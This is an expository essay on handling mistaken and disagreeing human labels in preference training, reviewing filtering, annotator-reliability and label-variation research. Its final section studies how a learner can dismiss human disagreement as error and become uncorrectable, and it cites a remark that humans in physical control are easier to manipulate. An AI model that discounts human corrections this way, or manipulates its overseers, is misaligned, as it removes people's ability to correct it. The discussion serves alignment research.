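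Filtering out labels presumed wrong can work worse than no filtering when the errors follow a pattern the method wasn't designed for. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots on comparisons between clips of movement. A scripted teacher with no private context picked the clip with the higher true reward, and the researchers then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, for example those on the most similar clips. They tested RIME, a leading method that filters out labels far from the reward model's predictions and that was designed mainly for uniform flips. Training with no filter beat RIME in most settings, though in one walking task RIME did better with flips tied to the force of the movements than with uniform ones. Li and colleagues also describe a hybrid case, in which errors cluster on pairs that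 look alike and that the reward model is unsure about. They expect the model to have trouble distinguishing ambiguous pairs from wrong labels there.

### Dropping suspected mislabels

Other methods try to find the wrong responses and remove them or reduce their influence. Fujisawa and colleagues point to a weakness of the losses above, which is that a recorded choice has more influence on training when the model gives it a lower probability. They prove that under ordinary DPO, label smoothing and the corrected loss, the influence of a flipped response never falls to zero, however extreme the response becomes.

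Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, multiplies a response's weight in training by the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, raised to a power γ. For example, if the model considers a response 5% likely, ordinary DPO gives it a weight of 0.95. With γ = 1, Hölder-DPO multiplies that by 0.05, which reduces it to about 0.05, so the response has little effect on the model. After training, the method flags low-probability responses as suspected mislabels and estimates what fraction of the dataset is wrong. Fujisawa and colleagues report that it found substantial noise in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and that removing the suspected mislabels improved several alignment methods.

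The detection assumes that the correct model reproduces the true preferences exactly and gives flipped responses a probability close to zero. This is plausible when one reply is obviously off topic, but it fails wherever people truly differ. If 83% of annotators prefer A, the correct model gives a response for B a probability of 17% whether it is genuine or flipped, because the model scores the replies without any information about the annotator.

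Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, look for labels that conflict with those of similar texts. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses labels for single replies rather than comparisons. A frozen language model turns each prompt and reply into a vector. The method then matches labelled examples with the reward model's predictions, and the penalty for a match grows with the distance between the two texts and the difference between the label and the prediction. It minimises the total penalty while matching a fixed fraction of the data, say 80%, and training ignores the rest. The fraction comes from a separate estimate of how many labels are wrong.

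With 20% of training labels flipped, SelectiveRM reduced the squared prediction error on HelpSteer, a human-labelled dataset, from 0.083 to 0.063. The best of fifteen rival methods reached 0.066. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the error fell from 0.089 to 0.057. A language model trained on the resulting scores gave safe answers to 74.5% of a set of adversarial prompts, up from 72.7%.

The method assumes that texts with similar meaning deserve similar scores, and that correct labels fit in with their neighbours better than wrong ones do. Annotators with private context break the second assumption because their labels contradict the consensus on similar texts, just as slips do. The filter also misses shared errors. If most annotators overrate long replies, their labels agree with one another, so the filter keeps them and discards those of the few who judged the content. Pan and colleagues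 acknowledge that noise which imitates consistent labels could defeat the method, but they present this as an adversarial scenario, when an ordinary bias towards length would have the same effect.

When experimenters flip labels artificially, they know which labels they reversed and can measure whether a method recovers from the errors. A good result shows that the method works if real errors resemble the simulated ones. But these tests treat the original labels as correct and every added dissent as an error, so they can't show how often a filter discards a response given for a good reason. To measure this, researchers could assign annotators to situations, such as reading in a hurry, hide the situations from the learner, and count how many well-founded responses it removes.

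### How much of HH-RLHF is wrong?

Pan and colleagues also estimated noise in real datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. It flagged 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF (125,334 of 321,600) and 47.77% in SHP, another human-labelled dataset, but only 6.09% in UltraFeedback and 3.58% in HelpSteer. They conclude that noise is pervasive and in some cases severe.

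A high figure can also mean that the classifier understood little about why people chose as they did. In a dataset with equal numbers of both labels, random guesses would conflict with half of them, and the figure for SHP is not far from that. Private context would have this effect, since the classifier can't predict choices from facts that it never sees. The form of the data may matter as well. Annotators of HH-RLHF indicated only which of two replies was better. If the classifier judged each reply separately, as the rest of the paper does, a good reply that lost to a slightly better one could look mislabelled. The low figure for UltraFeedback doesn't show that its labels are right, either, because one model may find another model's labels easy to predict. (HelpSteer's figure is lower still and its annotators were human, so this can't be the whole explanation.)

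An earlier paper, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), used a different standard. It compared the labels in HH-RLHF with the choices of eight reward models that had done well on a public benchmark, then checked this standard against people. None of the eight models matched the human label in 7.1% of cases, and only one to three did in another 18.7%. The claim that over 25% of the dataset is unreliable comes from adding these two figures. But the models also disagreed with each other on more than half of the comparisons, so there was often no common choice for the annotators to contradict.

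Yeh and colleagues then had three annotators judge 160 of the comparisons again, with the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad", and explain each answer. The researchers used these explanations to sort the problems by cause. Among cases where all eight models and most of the new annotators disagreed with the original label, 64% were plain mislabelling. In one case that is hard to attribute to private context, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the original annotator chose a reply that suggested board games again over one that proposed dancing, hiking and cooking.

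Disagreements among the new annotators rarely came from mislabelling (2%). Most came from different thresholds for the same criterion (37%), different criteria (29%) or questions of taste (28%). A filter that removed everything conflicting with the reward models would not distinguish these cases from the board-game reply.

The samples give only a rough idea of scale, with 40 comparisons for each level of agreement. If the 64% held for every comparison on which no model agreed with the label, clear mistakes in that group would make up less than 5% of HH-RLHF. The other groups may contain more, but this share is far below 25% or 39%.

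Yeh and colleagues used these findings to clean the dataset more selectively. They reversed the labels that contradicted all eight reward models, and removed low-agreement comparisons from the harmlessness data, where both replies were often bad. They kept the other disputed comparisons because those seemed to reflect differences between people. A model trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts, and it beat the variants trained on data where labels that contradicted the reward models were simply reversed or deleted. GPT-4o was the judge, so the result shows that cleaning with models produces replies that another model prefers. Accuracy at predicting preferences also rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was tested on its own version of the test set, and labels already filtered using reward models are probably easier to predict.

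An annotator may have a reason for a label that every model disagrees with. In one example, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. One reply recommended a bed and some toys, and the other suggested talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs. The annotator chose the second. All eight models ranked the first higher, and Yeh and colleagues present it as the obviously better reply. The annotator may have misclicked, or may have found the second reply funny. Yeh and colleagues recommend asking annotators to recheck labels that every model disagrees with, which would at least give this annotator a chance to explain the choice.

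## Estimating how reliable each annotator is

The corrections and filters described so far use the texts and labels but mostly ignore which annotator gave each response. If a developer records this and has several annotators judge the same pairs, it can give less weight to responses from annotators who often disagree with the others.

### Error rates without an answer key

The standard method comes from medicine, where different observers may record different answers for the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true answer.

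Their model gives every item one true label, which nobody sees, and every annotator an error table. Each row of the table lists how often the annotator gives each response when a particular label is true. For example, when A is truly better, an annotator called Fay might choose A 90% of the time and B 10%. If we knew the true labels, we could fill in the tables by counting. If we knew the tables, we could work out which labels are likely. Since we know neither, the method alternates between them:

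1. Start with a rough guess at the labels, such as the share of annotators who chose each reply.
2. Fill in the error tables from the guess. A pair with a 70% probability of being truly A counts as 0.7 of a pair in the A row and 0.3 in the B row.
3. Recalculate the labels from the tables. For each possible label, multiply how common it is by each annotator's table entry for the response she gave, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 100%.
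4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose Fay is right 90% of the time, Gus 80% and Ben 70%, their errors are independent, and A and B are equally common as true labels. Fay chooses A, while Gus and Ben choose B. The probability of these three responses is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if the true label is A and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if it is B, so Fay's response counts for almost as much as the other two together.

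The method can find these accuracies without an answer key because accurate annotators agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do. If each annotator is equally accurate on both labels, with accuracies a₁ and a₂, two annotators agree with probability a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Fay and Gus agree 74% of the time, Fay and Ben 66%, and Gus and Ben 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two values that involve Fay and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2a − 1 for Fay. Its positive square root is 0.8, so her accuracy is 90%, and the same calculation gives 80% for Gus and 70% for Ben. But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, and accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates. This is the double negation again, and it is usually resolved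 by assuming that annotators as a group do better than chance. *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (2024), which uses similarity to other workers as a stand-in for accuracy, proves that this condition is sufficient in its setting.

This multiplication requires the annotators' errors to be independent given the true label. If we know the true label for a pair, learning that Gus got it wrong must tell us nothing about whether Ben did. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes this as the model's key assumption, and the model as a simplification that has proved very useful.

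Estimating how reliable each annotator is can be useful when items have right answers. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators who missed correct matches more often than they raised false ones. With three responses per item, a majority vote recovered 79.4% of the labels. Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% because it could estimate a separate error rate for each kind of mistake.

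### The same score for carelessness and private context

Ben reads carelessly and makes mistakes on 30% of pairs. Dana reads carefully and makes no mistakes, but on 30% of pairs, something the developer doesn't see, such as reading on her phone, makes the other reply better for her, so she chooses it. If these pairs are unrelated to the ones that Fay and Gus get wrong, Dana agrees with Fay 66% of the time and with Gus 62%, just as Ben does. Dawid-Skene therefore gives both Ben and Dana an accuracy of about 0.7.

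This is a fair description of Ben. His response multiplies the odds of a label by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and since nobody knows when he slipped, the developer can't do much better. The description is wrong for Dana on every pair. On 70% of pairs she is always right about the shared label, so her response deserves far more weight. On the rest she accurately reports her own needs, which gives no information about what is better for everyone else.

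A finer error table helps a little. Suppose we label replies as "detailed" and "short" instead of A and B, and each is truly better half the time. Suppose also that Dana's circumstances only favour short replies. Her table then shows 40% accuracy when the detailed reply is better and 100% when the short one is, while Ben's shows 70% in both rows. But an annotator who stops reading long replies halfway through could produce the same table as Dana.

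In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) describe their task as inferring "consensus categories", which is a better name than "true labels" for what agreement between annotators can reveal. They also criticize Dawid-Skene for ignoring how hard each item is. Hard items make annotators err together, so even ordinary difficulty breaks the independence assumption.

### When two annotators share a context

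Suppose Erin also reads on her phone, which changes how the replies look to her in the same 30% of pairs as for Dana. The developer has responses from Dana, Erin and Fay. Dana and Erin agree every time, and each agrees with Fay 66% of the time. The left-hand sides of the formula are now 1, 0.32 and 0.32, so Dana's squared value is 1 × 0.32/0.32 = 1. The method gives estimated accuracies of 100% for Dana and Erin and 66% for Fay, who slips on only 10% of pairs. The result would be the same if Dana and Erin had no phones and overrated short replies on those pairs.

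With more annotators like Fay, the consensus would shift back and the estimated reliabilities of Dana and Erin would return to about 0.7 each. The method would still treat their responses as independent. When both choose B, it multiplies the odds of B by 2.3 twice, or by about 5.4 in total, although the second response adds no information to the first.

Tests with language models as annotators show how large the effect can be. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones, and keeping only the best model from each family didn't help. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Dawid-Skene recovered 70.7% of the labels, against 72.0% for a majority vote. On three other datasets, it did slightly better than the majority vote on one and about the same on two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points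 out that such models share training data and model families. People from one country who work from the same instructions also have much in common, but how much their errors overlap has to be measured separately.

*CARE* (2026) tries to fix the model by adding hidden factors that several judges share, alongside the factor for true quality. It proves that the shared factors can be separated from true quality under certain conditions. Applied to Dana and Erin, such a model might well detect a factor they share. It would then remove that factor as a confounder, which is correct if they share a bias but not if they share a need.

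### Reliability in preference training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply Dawid-Skene to language model training in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their method, RGPO, uses three labels (A is better, B is better, tie) and assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference. They don't claim that there is one objectively correct answer, only that the estimate combines conflicting responses into a coherent signal. An annotator's reliability is the average of the diagonal entries in her table, where her response matches the estimated label.

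RGPO then drops estimated ties, gives every other comparison a single direction, and weights it by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. In the running example, if all 100 annotators were equally reliable and the method estimated that A was better, the comparison would enter DPO as "A is better" with a weight of 0.56. A unanimous comparison would have a weight of 0.88 (both with the method's scaling coefficient at 1). The thirty responses for B reduce the weight, but they no longer push the model towards B. The score gap between A and B therefore grows more slowly, but nothing stops it from growing.

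RGPO raised DPO's win rate on one benchmark of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%, using Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and the MultiPref dataset. Most other combinations of model, dataset and training method also improved, though a few got slightly worse. These benchmarks use a language model as the judge and reward replies with broad appeal, so their scores wouldn't show the loss of Dana's responses.

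The reliability scores should be interpreted with care. The average across MultiPref's 227 annotators was 0.646, and Huang and colleagues traced the scores below 0.4 mainly to people who had judged very few comparisons. Even with a perfect answer key, an accuracy estimate based on ten judgements from someone who is right 70% of the time would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated the first listed judgement for every comparison as one person's, the second as another's, and so on. The scores differ between positions, but nobody knows how many people contributed to each position.

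Huang and colleagues also claim that the method doesn't penalize annotators for working on ambiguous comparisons. This seems doubtful. When the estimated label is close to 50/50, step 2 gives an annotator about half credit whatever she chose, so someone who gets many of these comparisons will tend to score lower.

Other methods build reliability into the Bradley-Terry model. They give annotator j a rationality parameter β, which multiplies the score gap:

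P(j chooses A) = σ(β_j × (r(A) − r(B)))

With a gap of 2, an annotator with β = 1 chooses A 88% of the time, one with β = 0.5 chooses it 73% of the time, and one with β = 0 chooses at random. As β grows without limit, the probability that the annotator picks the higher-scoring option approaches 1. Unlike the flip model of the previous section, this model predicts that even weak annotators rarely miss an obvious difference. Only relative values of β matter, since doubling every β and halving every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

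*Finding the Signal in the Spam* uses the same alternating approach to learn the parameters and the scores together, for crowdworkers who may lack knowledge or click through tasks for the money. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference*, reduce the weight of raters who appear unreliable or remove them. Dana would get a low β from either kind of method, even if she gave the same answer every time, because β measures how closely her choices follow the shared scores.

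Some versions let β go below zero. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models that can detect annotators who systematically report the opposite of their view, and then flip those annotators' responses. This makes sense for saboteurs, but suppose an annotator always reads on a phone and always wants the short reply, while most people want the detailed one. On pairs that differ mainly in length, the model could not distinguish her from a saboteur, and it would treat her choices of short replies as evidence for long ones.

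### Letting β depend on the topic or the response

One fixed β per annotator is open to the objection from Liu and colleagues that reliability varies with the type of prompt. Letting β vary by topic fixes this but leaves fewer responses for each estimate. A developer can save data by predicting β from annotators' traits, such as training or country, and then everyone with the same trait shares the consequences. If British annotators often reject replies about quarterbacks, a model with a β for each country will conclude that British annotators are unreliable about football. (Giving each group its own scores as well would avoid this, and the question of what such models learn comes later.)

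*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how closely an annotator's feedback is likely to match her true preferences, given what she can be expected to know and judge. If she cannot check a claim about chemistry, her choice between two chemistry replies should count for less. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

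*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) bases this adjustment on signals such as clicks, time spent and a model's prediction of how hard the comparison is. Adjusting for difficulty has the clear advantage of not singling out dissenters. If a pair is hard to judge, the seventy responses lose as much weight as the thirty. Time spent is harder to interpret, because being in a hurry can be a reason for a response as well as a cause of error.

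Horter and colleagues object that lowering β for every response to a difficult pair also discards the people who avoided the mistake. Their example is the Linda problem. Participants read that Linda was a politically active student, and most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. Someone trained in statistics may get this right, and her response is especially valuable. They therefore set β for each response:

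β = σ(k × (θ − D))

Here D is a language model's estimate of the probability that this choice reflects a cognitive bias, θ is a threshold, and k controls how sharply β falls around θ. On the larger of their two datasets they used θ = 0.4 and k = 30, so β falls steeply, from 0.95 at D = 0.3 to 0.05 at D = 0.5.

The experiments used multiple-choice questions designed to trigger known biases. The researchers reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, then simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model. Before this training, the model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time on the larger dataset.

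| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β set per response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method can overturn a majority because it doesn't use agreement as its standard. With β at 0.95 for one correct response and 0.05 for each of three biased ones, the correct response at first has more than six times as much effect on the score gap as the other three combined. On the smaller dataset, which had only 21 test questions, a version based only on whether the question tended to trigger bias scored 9.4%, no better than the 9.9% with β fixed at 1. The version based only on the chosen response scored 54.6%.

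The improvement depends heavily on the judge. All 21 types of bias that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy improved by more than 80 points, while the four it detected with under 55% accuracy improved by one point at most. The method also relies on a small answer key. On the larger dataset, the judge needed 20 labelled examples for each type of bias to correct cases where it consistently identified the wrong answer as biased, and the researchers chose θ and k to separate correct from biased answers on a validation set.

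Simulated annotators gave all the labels in the experiments, none of them had private context, and every question had a right answer. The experiments show that the method can recover from known errors when another model recognizes them, but not how it would treat Dana's choice of the short reply. The judge would see the prompt, the two replies and her choice, and would have to guess whether she had a reason. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but answer that they reinterpret people's choices only where psychologists have long shown that people reason badly. Even in those cases, it can be hard to rule out that someone read the question differently. Some psychologists have argued that many participants take "bank teller" in the Linda problem to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case their answer can be correct.

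A developer can also model what the annotator believed, which affects how to interpret her response as well as how much weight to give it. If she preferred a piece of code because she wrongly thought the system had tested it, her choice is good evidence that she values tested code. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* formalizes this idea and works out when ambiguity remains. This approach requires some account of her beliefs, which the response alone doesn't provide.

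### Test questions with known answers

Developers often mix in test questions whose answers they already know, such as the pairs with a wrong sum mentioned earlier. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an annotator who is either fully committed or guessing. On this model, Ben guesses on 60% of pairs, since half of his guesses are right. Developers can measure how often he guesses directly with test questions, because reading on a phone gives nobody a reason to prefer a wrong sum.

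Ben will get about 14 of 20 such questions right, and his chance of getting all 20 is less than one in a thousand. Dana will get all of them. The test separates two annotators whom Dawid-Skene scored the same. Hugo differs from both. He reads attentively and has no special circumstances, but he overrates short replies in a way he would take back on reflection.

| Annotator | Cause of dissent | Accuracy estimated from agreement | Score on arithmetic test questions |
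|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Random slips | 70% | 70% |
| Dana | Private context | 70% | 100% |
| Hugo | Systematic error | 70% | 100% |

A low agreement score is good evidence of unreliability when the annotator has judged many pairs, her dissent follows no pattern, and she also fails easy test questions. Giving her the same pairs again would be another check. If she passes the test and her dissent clusters on one kind of reply, carelessness is a poor explanation. The developer has then found either someone like Dana or someone like Hugo, but can't tell which from the test. An annotator who does well on sums may also still judge harder pairs badly.

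Test questions become much less informative when their answers are opinions. For *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of videos labelled with people's affective states, the researchers created "gold standard" labels for 1,157 clips, checked 1,690 crowdworkers against them, and removed the "faulty" annotators before running Dawid-Skene. Some of those workers surely clicked at random. Others may have read a face differently, and a gold label for how engaged someone looks is also a human impression. OpenAI ran a similar test when it chose the InstructGPT contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers' rankings. If those rankings favour detailed replies, a 75% cutoff would exclude Dana as well as Ben.

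## The case for treating every response as valid

Most of the methods described so far give less weight to Dana, the careful annotator who reads on her phone, because her choices differ from the shared answer. A developer could avoid this by treating every response as valid.

Research on labelled data has moved partly towards this view. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between annotators that are plausible rather than mistaken. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that the views can't all hold. In one of her examples, one person asks "Everything ok?" and another answers "I'm just mad at my agent." Annotators who have to label the answer as yes or no can reasonably choose different labels.

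Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, apply the idea to preference data. Researchers used to discard variation as noise and later used it as a signal to improve their models. Xu, Santosh and Plank want them to treat it as a *Selbstzweck*, Kant's word for an end in itself, because it reflects the variety of human values. They cite a study of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error. (This leaves out errors that every annotator made.)

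Neither paper defends the literal claim that every response is valid, since both treat slips as errors. Plank concedes that telling errors from signal is an important and largely overlooked challenge. How far one can extend their position depends on what "valid" means.

### Three meanings of "valid"

A response can be valid because it sincerely reports the annotator's judgement, because it is evidence about which output is better, or because it should carry some weight in deciding what the system does. Each of these can be true without the others.

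An annotator might prefer a reply that gives the wrong maximum dose of a painkiller because she misremembers the dose. Her response is sincere, but it is poor evidence about which reply is correct, and the correct dose doesn't depend on how annotators vote. Another annotator might have no opinion about two chemistry answers and copy the choice of the chemist at the next desk. Her response is good evidence even though it doesn't report her own judgement. On a representative panel that decides whether an assistant should take sides in political controversies, a member might vote against her own view to please a friend. Her vote still counts, as it would in an election, even though it is neither sincere nor informative.

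Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes evidence from authority, which is a share in deciding. Annotators provide evidence when what they say gives developers a reason to believe something, but they have authority when developers have a reason to act because of who the annotators are. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any authority. A random or representative sample of the public could have it if the developers agreed to be bound by the result, but developers seldom say so explicitly.

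Coyne also describes a role in which responses have neither kind of force. Annotators extend the developers' own preferences to cases the developers have no time to judge, and the developers may overrule any response they disagree with. He places InstructGPT here because its developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". By contrast, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and banned only a small number whose work was very poor. Coyne reads this as treating responses as evidence.

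He recommends choosing the role separately for each kind of question, which changes what a dissenting response means.

| Question | Role that Coyne recommends | What a dissenting response means |
|---|---|---|
| Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about customers | A departure from the developers' taste, which they may overrule |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts | A reason for doubt, as strong as the annotator's knowledge |
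| Is it offensive to repeat certain words from popular songs? | Evidence about community standards | Part of the answer, since the community may be split |
| Should the assistant take a stance on a political controversy? | Authority | A vote |

### What the annotator may know

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. The family doctor knows that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would set the formula aside, however good its record, because it has no input for broken legs.

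A reward model that assigns 95% probability to the detailed reply has the same limitation if its inputs don't include phone use. Its confidence comes from cases where the missing fact usually made no difference. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues more generally that when people have information missing from the training data, there is reason to believe that no algorithm, however sophisticated, can make their expertise unnecessary.

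Meehl is better known for finding that simple formulas often predict better than experts. This is compatible with his broken-leg example if experts also see exceptions where there are none. The example is unusually easy, because a doctor can verify a broken leg and it almost always keeps someone at home. Most private reasons are harder to check and less decisive.

Evidence from people who work with algorithms is mixed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who use a risk score to screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was an incorrect estimate of the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their disagreement was therefore some evidence that the tool had made a mistake.

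Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% beat it. According to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a 2024 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the better judges gave weight to facts that the algorithm ignored, such as substance abuse and whether a defendant could pay. The weaker judges released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case about someone who had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release. Both groups had private context, but only the better judges used it well.

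A judgement that departs from the model's prediction can therefore be more informative than the prediction, but this doesn't show that most such judgements are. The argument is strongest when annotators judge replies to their own requests, because they know more about their own needs than a judge knows about a stranger's future conduct. It is weaker when they guess what a customer wanted, as the InstructGPT contractors usually did.

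Annotators bring false beliefs as well as private knowledge. An annotator who misremembers a painkiller dose probably wants the safe dose, as everyone does. A developer who treats her choice as valid trains the model towards a reply she would reject if she looked up the number.

### Whose standard of error

A developer can call a response wrong only by comparing it with some standard, and the labels don't supply one. This is a practical consequence of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. On this view, every correction relies on the developer's own opinion of what annotators should have said. The title of a position paper, *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026), sums up the idea.

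An experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, shows how much depends on the developer's choice. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

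| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

A dissenting label in the second group means that either the annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. In the first group, the same label might express a different belief. The wording of the third group's question implied that there was a standard, but without the details people seem to have fallen back on their own views. High agreement in the second group shows that people can apply a written rule, but it isn't evidence that the rule is right.

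Röttger and colleagues think the right approach depends on what the dataset is for. A researcher who wants to study beliefs about hate speech should encourage annotators to differ, while an engineer who enforces a platform's policy needs labels that follow the policy. They object to datasets whose creators never chose between the two approaches. Another advantage of a written standard is that outsiders can read it and argue with it.

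The argument is right that corrections need a standard, but a developer who leaves responses alone still isn't neutral, because the developer wrote the question, recruited the annotators and chose how to combine their answers. In the experiment, the instructions changed what people answered before anyone corrected anything.

A judgement can also be wrong by a standard other than the developer's. The choice of the board-game reply in HH-RLHF was wrong by the standard of the user, who had asked for something else. An annotator who sees her choice again and takes it back is correcting it by her own standard.

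The complaint that a developer is importing its own view is fair when the developer claims to do something else. A company that says its model reflects the public's preferences, but removes annotators who disagree with its staff, has misdescribed its product. Coyne worries that such a company could also blame harmful outputs on annotators who never had the power to decide.

### Losing a perspective

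Random slips hit different people on different items. A group with its own needs or values can lose on every item that matters to it. Suppose that 10% of annotators belong to such a group, that all of them choose B on a certain kind of pair, and that everyone else chooses A. If five randomly drawn annotators judge each pair and the majority decides, B wins only when at least three of the five come from the group:

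10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

A tenth of the annotators therefore determine fewer than one label in a hundred. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when people vote on many issues and those who lose on one may win on another. On these pairs, the same group loses almost every time.

The loss can matter for accuracy as well as fairness. When annotators judge whether a reply would cause harm, the people exposed to that harm may be the ones who can anticipate it. Coyne infers from this that a developer needs annotators in proportion to the population to learn how a community's views are distributed, but that variety matters more than proportion for finding as many harms as possible.

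But a pattern shared by a group can also be a systematic error. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which annotators who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The more natural explanation is that readers unfamiliar with the dialect misjudged it, even though their ratings may well have been sincere and differed by demographic group, as perspectives would. Targeted instructions also reduced the bias. A developer who preserved every rating as a valid perspective would have harmed speakers of the dialect.

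Some responses express no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that researchers should check whether responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. It distinguishes genuine preferences from answers given without any opinion, preferences formed on the spot, and artefacts of how researchers asked. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Their answers may be consistent and sincere, yet differ only because they are answering different questions. A clearer question would then be a more sensible remedy than a separate model for each annotator. These distinctions affect results, since removing the least consistent annotators from one dataset reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

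This also makes it awkward to call variation an end in itself. If two annotators differ because one misunderstood the form, neither has any interest in preserving the difference. Kant applied the term to persons, and respecting these two would involve helping them say what they meant.

### When disagreement becomes proof of error

A learner that can dismiss disagreement as error may become impossible to correct. Suppose a system gives a 99% probability that reply A is better than reply B, and assumes that annotators independently choose the wrong reply 20% of the time. Each response for B divides the odds on A by 0.8/0.2, or four. The odds fall from 99 to about 25, 6, 1.5 and then 0.4, so the system favors B after four such responses.

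Now let the system also consider the possibility that annotators are misled about this pair and choose wrongly 80% of the time. It initially gives this a probability of 10%. A long run of responses for B then has two serious explanations:

- B is better and annotators are reliable: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009
- A is better and annotators are misled: 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099

Both explanations predict the responses equally well, so further responses for B never change the ratio of 11 to 1 between them. The system's probability for A drops to about 92% and stays there, even after a million people have chosen B. The corrections have mainly taught the system that people can't judge this matter, raising its probability that annotators are misled from 10% to 92%.

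A system is sometimes right to keep answer A when many annotators choose B, because B may be a popular falsehood. But a system that started with the wrong answer would respond to those annotators in exactly the same way.

This problem is central to a published exchange about human oversight. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (December 2024), Jain and Bridgers proposed combining human and AI judgements to supervise advanced AI, arguing that the two have different strengths. They said that humans are, by definition, more accurate than AI about human values. Charlie Steiner disagreed in a comment on the post.

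In the comments on *Human-AI Complementarity*, Sophie Bridgers accepted, for herself and her co-authors, that people can misjudge their own values under time pressure or without the relevant expertise, and that "accuracy" had been a misleading word. But she argued that humans are by definition the source of information about human values, and that if no human would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions, the action isn't in line with human values. She suggested improving those conditions through deliberation, expert judgement and help from AI. For instance, an AI could turn people's answers to questions about their values into a draft constitution for them to criticize. It could then push back on criticisms that contradicted their earlier answers, so that they had to re-examine their reasoning.

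Steiner agreed about the source of the information but thought that trying to make people more accurate would fail. People aren't very consistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions change with what they happen to have read and how someone frames an argument. Some might also see their snap judgements as an important part of being human. He wanted AI to "learn a notion of human values that's robust to our inconsistency and disagreement". A good enough system could then predict what a human committee would say about a proposal and use the prediction as feedback, so the committee wouldn't need to meet. He added that humans in physical control are easier to manipulate.

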